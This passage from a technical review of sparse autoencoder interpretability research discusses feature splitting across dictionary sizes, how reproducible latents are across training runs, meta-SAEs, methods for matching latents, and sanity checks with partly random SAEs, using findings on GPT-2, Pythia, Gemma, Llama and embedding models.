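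*Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* examines hyphen latents in dictionaries trained on the output of gelu-1l's MLP layer, with the same two dictionary sizes as A/0 and A/1. In the dictionary of 512 latents, latent 240 fires on hyphens in various compounds, such as "single-camera", "long-standing" and "60-day". An existing dictionary of 4,096 latents has a narrower latent for the hyphen after a word that expresses a count, as in "multi-millionaire". The paper tests whether new dictionaries of 4,096 latents reliably divide the hyphens in this way.

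Ordinary training did not consistently produce the split. One approach started from the small dictionary's weights and set latent 240 to zero when calculating the loss, which produced the split with one random seed but not with another. Three more runs used only training data that activated latent 240, each with random starting weights and its own seed, and all three produced the split. A run on the same data with only 512 latents did not, so the extra latents mattered as well as the data.

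The filtered data was about 72% the size of the original. Hyphens make up far less than 72% of tokens, so the filter probably kept whole passages that contain a hyphen. If so, it made the relevant hyphens at most about 1.4 times as common (1/0.72). If such a small change determined whether the latent split, the latent was close to the threshold for splitting. With only a dozen runs, the result may also be partly due to chance.

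The base64 split was observed in only one dictionary of each size, so it could be just as sensitive to the training run. The letter latent is less likely than the other two to depend on the training run, because it has a close counterpart in the twin transformer's dictionary.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A few chosen examples can't show how much of a larger dictionary consists of splits. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024) introduced a way to measure this, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed it further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8, doubling the number of latents each time, from 768 to 98,304.

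They then took each latent from the dictionary of 1,536, added it to the dictionary of 768 and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the smaller dictionary lacks what the latent represents, the error should fall. If the smaller dictionary already represents it, the reconstruction includes the same thing twice and the error should rise. The outcome depended on how similar the latent's decoder direction was to the closest one in the smaller dictionary, with the turning point at a cosine similarity of about 0.7:

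| Highest similarity to the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 latents | 29 latents |
| Above 0.7 | 281 latents | 598 latents |

The researchers call the latents in the first row novel latents and those in the second row reconstruction latents. One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its closest neighbour in the smaller dictionary fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and their similarity is only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%.

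By this measure, 43% of the larger dictionary's latents add new coverage and 57% represent what the smaller dictionary already covered. (The 2024 write-up's summary gives about 35% and 65%, which doesn't match the counts for this pair.) The 57% also includes latents that carry over almost unchanged, such as the one for "with", which has a similarity of 0.99 between the two dictionaries. Since the smaller dictionary has only 768 latents, at least 111 of the 879 reconstruction latents must share their closest match with another. The number that come from splits could be much higher, but it can't be determined from the counts alone.

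The boundary between splitting and new coverage isn't sharp either. About a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, so they captured something the smaller dictionary lacked.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The much larger share of novel latents between dictionaries of different sizes must therefore come mostly from the difference in size, not from differences between training runs.

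In the next experiment, the researchers linked latents across the two dictionaries whenever their similarity was above 0.7, which gave groups of related latents. They then replaced a group's latents from the smaller dictionary with its latents from the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents per token, but usually increased the error. If finer latents mainly captured distinctions that a coarse latent missed, we would expect the error to fall. The result better fits the rival explanation, that splitting mainly improves sparsity.

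This evidence isn't decisive, though, because an SAE's latents are trained together, and a group moved on its own is separated from the latents it was trained with. When the researchers added the novel latents first and then made the swaps one by one, the error fell on average.

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they are combinations.

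The researchers also found a clear split by subject. In a comment on the 2024 write-up, one of them reported that a weekday latent in the smallest dictionary is replaced by latents for single days in the 49,152-latent dictionary. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day latents' directions, which is consistent with both the resolution account and hedging. The larger dictionary also has a few latents that each cover more than one day.

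In another experiment, they started with the smallest dictionary and went through the next six in order of size, keeping only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything already kept. They kept about 40,000 of the 97,536 latents in these seven dictionaries. After they retrained the decoder, this combined dictionary had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304 latents. But it also had far more latents active per token, so the comparison doesn't show that the discarded latents were useless.

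The method gave similar results on Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B, but the turning point on Gemma was a similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. The shares therefore depend on a threshold that researchers have to set separately for each model.

In a case study of Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and compared its closest neighbours in dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 latents. The larger dictionary has a latent for Brexit, whereas the most similar latent in the smaller one covers historical movements in general. They take this as evidence that wider SAEs learn entirely new features, but splitting a general latent into more specific ones would also produce this pattern. Adding the Brexit latent to the smaller dictionary and measuring the error, as in the GPT-2 experiments, would help distinguish the two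 explanations.

Leask and colleagues also trained classifiers that used only the best single latent from each GPT-2 dictionary. Across eight datasets, accuracy had no consistent relationship with dictionary size. This is weaker evidence in favor of larger dictionaries than OpenAI's researchers found on their 61 tasks.

### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from an average of four out of 2,304 smaller parts.

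Many of the parts make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent include sport, Ireland and words that start with R. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

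The parts also closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar latent from an SAE of comparable size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So, as expected from the sparsity argument, a large dictionary's latents can be described, at least roughly, as sums of a small dictionary's latents.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and information specific to Einstein could lie in the other 45%. Under the resolution account, a feature for Einstein would also lie close to those for other scientists and share a component with them, so a meta-SAE would find that component even if GPT-2 had a separate feature for Einstein. To test this, one could remove only the unexplained part of the Einstein latent's direction from GPT-2's activations. If the model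 then got worse specifically at predicting text about Einstein, the latent would represent something beyond the components the meta-SAE found.

### When a general latent returns

Two studies looked at text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector rather than one per token. In one, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers. They matched latents across dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and found that some split and others recurred. But the larger dictionaries could also use more latents for each abstract (16, 32 and 64 respectively), so differences between them might not be due to size.

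Researchers also found families within a single dictionary, with a broad latent alongside narrower ones on related subjects. A narrow latent doesn't always replace the broad one. Similarly, Sonnet's largest dictionary still had latents for San Francisco in general.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their theory, which is close to the 2023 conjecture, predicts that larger dictionaries recover more of a model's features, starting with the most common. If so, a general latent that disappears through splitting should come back once the dictionary is large enough for both the general feature and the specific ones.

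Researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. When they compared activations instead of directions, the match rate was 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Most latents at that size were therefore not replaced by narrower ones.

One latent that did split responds to the prefix "a". In the smallest dictionary, it fires on at least 88% of examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent fires on only 24% of "ab" examples and 34% of "ap" examples, while new latents for "ab" and "ap" fire on 87% and 89% of them, respectively. Each new latent's direction combines the largest dictionary's direction for that prefix with a smaller amount of its direction for "a", as expected if the new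 latent had absorbed part of the general feature. Still larger dictionaries again have a latent for "a" in general.

This apparent success for the theory may have another explanation, because the number of active latents changed along with dictionary size. The four smallest dictionaries used 32 active latents per text, and the two largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries to 128, the temporary loss of the general latent disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

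That is some of the most direct evidence for the rival explanation, since the embedding model and the dictionary sizes stayed the same. It also suggests the damage is avoidable. In the largest dictionary for one model, the researchers found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents, such as food and potatoes. These pairs are consistent with Dorrell's proof, which rules out strictly nested pairs only at the optimum of an L1-penalized loss. These SAEs have no L1 penalty, and the researchers identified the pairs by correlation, which doesn't require strict nesting.

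The embedding results may not carry over to base64. An embedding describes a whole text, and many things can be true of a text at once, so a limit of 32 latents may be more restrictive for an embedding than for a single token. Retraining dictionaries the sizes of A/0 and A/1 with a range of L1 coefficients would test this. If a weaker penalty brought back a latent for all base64 text alongside those for digits and encoded text, the penalty was probably why the general latent disappeared.

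### Agreement between training runs

If a split reflects something in the model, it should recur when researchers train the SAE again. The median correlation of 0.72 between latents in A/1 and their best matches in B/1 was encouraging, especially because the two SAEs came from different transformers. Later studies changed only the SAE's random seed, not the model, which should produce closer matches.

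In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order shared only 42% of their latents. Both were TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. An algorithm paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

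Leask and colleagues' figure of 94% seems to contradict the 42% figure, but they compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs had an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do. The early reports used the L1 penalty too, so their latents may be repeatable at a rate above 42%.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents. This result is harder to reconcile with the 2023 conjecture, which implies that agreement should rise with dictionary size. One possible reason for the drop is that their larger SAEs needed more training, since agreement rose with training time. But if agreement also falls with size among fully trained SAEs, that would suggest that extra latents can divide the same activity in many equally good ways.

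A latent without a partner in the other run can still be easy to interpret. One fires on articles and other common words in legal and formal text, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the early example of "the" in mathematics. Its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts when the latent fires. The closest latent in the second run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked the example because it scored well, so it doesn't show how often such latents fail to recur, but a clear description evidently doesn't guarantee that a second run will find the same latent.

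In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each latent recurs across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

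The unstable latents fire less often and tend to respond to the surface form of text. Their descriptions mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing stable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Even so, the unstable latents as a group span much the same part of the activation space from run to run, so they aren't just noise. Each SAE divides that part differently. Some families could be like this, with a real region of activity and arbitrary boundaries inside it. The latents for parts of words and characters, such as " P" and the first byte of an Arabic letter, are the early examples most like the unstable group. But they also have a clear relationship to what comes next, so it would be premature to assume they are unstable.

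### What counts as the same latent

These percentages depend on how researchers match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that even when two SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents with identical decoder directions may never fire together. They also proved that latents can fire identically while their decoder directions are perpendicular.

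They also worked out what an ideal split looks like. Suppose a coarse latent splits into several narrower ones that have the same decoder direction, never overlap and together fire exactly as the coarse latent did. Let $m$ be the coarse latent's energy, meaning its average squared activation, and $m_i$ the energy of one of the narrower latents. The cosine similarity of the two latents' activations is then

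$$\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If a coarse latent splits into three equal parts, each part has an activation similarity of 0.58 to it. A study that required a similarity of 0.7 would count all three as unrelated to the coarse latent, even though the split added and removed no activity. Only a part with at least 49% of the coarse latent's energy would meet that threshold. Comparing decoder directions would match all three perfectly, as would the masked similarity that Bricken and colleagues used.

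Suvorikova and colleagues' method assigns each latent's energy to latents in the other dictionary so that the overall mismatch is low. Two small SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds each have a latent that responds to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The first is therefore mostly contained in the second, which a single similarity score would not show.

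This method comes close to measuring how much of A/0/45's activity the three later latents account for, which is the measurement missing for base64. But Suvorikova and colleagues compared only SAEs of equal size, so they haven't yet applied it to a real split.

In larger dictionaries, the latents with the least energy, which together had 10% of the total, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between runs. Averaging over a whole dictionary can therefore make high-energy latents look less repeatable than they are.

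### Dictionaries with random parts

The shuffled-weights control of 2023 showed that an SAE can produce readable latents even when the transformer has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained three versions on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. One kept the decoder's random starting directions, another kept the encoder's, and the third required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

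The third version did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. It scored about 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from one latent, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

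Calling these directions random is a little misleading, though, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a latent to turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. Even if the best direction for a latent is perpendicular to its starting one, the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so it can still learn a lot. The stricter versions, which kept the decoder or encoder completely fixed, did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the third version and 85% for an ordinary SAE. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

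Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The dictionaries had as many latents as features, so a shortage of latents can't explain the missed features.

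This makes the readability of the early examples' latents much weaker evidence. The 2023 readability test is good evidence that A/1's latents are clearer than neurons, but weak evidence that the transformer itself uses those units. Successful interventions, including the clamping test on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, are also less conclusive than they seemed, because the partly random SAEs did equally well on the editing test.

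The best evidence for the base64 digit latent is that its logit weights match the tokenizer's rule. None of the evaluations in the random-parts experiment tested this kind of prediction. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't conclude that SAEs fail to work.

Training the restricted SAEs at several dictionary sizes would show whether a broad latent is also replaced by narrower ones when the decoder directions are random and fixed. If it is, then splitting, as judged by when latents fire, would not require the SAE to learn the model's directions.

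### The five examples

No one seems to have published a re-test of any of the five main examples on the model it came from. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers can't train new dictionaries on it. The table therefore compares each example with the closest finding from another model.

| Early example | Re-tested in the same model | Closest result elsewhere | Has a similar split appeared? |
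|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | None known | Base64 latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | No. Later work cites the three-way split without repeating it |
| Arabic | None known | Small groups of latents for single languages in Gemma 2 and Llama models | No. Nobody traced these groups across dictionary sizes |
| "The" in mathematics | None known | A latent for articles in legal text in Pythia 160M, without a close match in a second run | No. The latent comes from one dictionary size |
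| " P" | None known | A hyphen latent in gelu-1l that divides by context | Yes, but not consistently under ordinary training |
| San Francisco | None known | A weekday latent in GPT-2 small that divides into single days | Yes, for a different subject |
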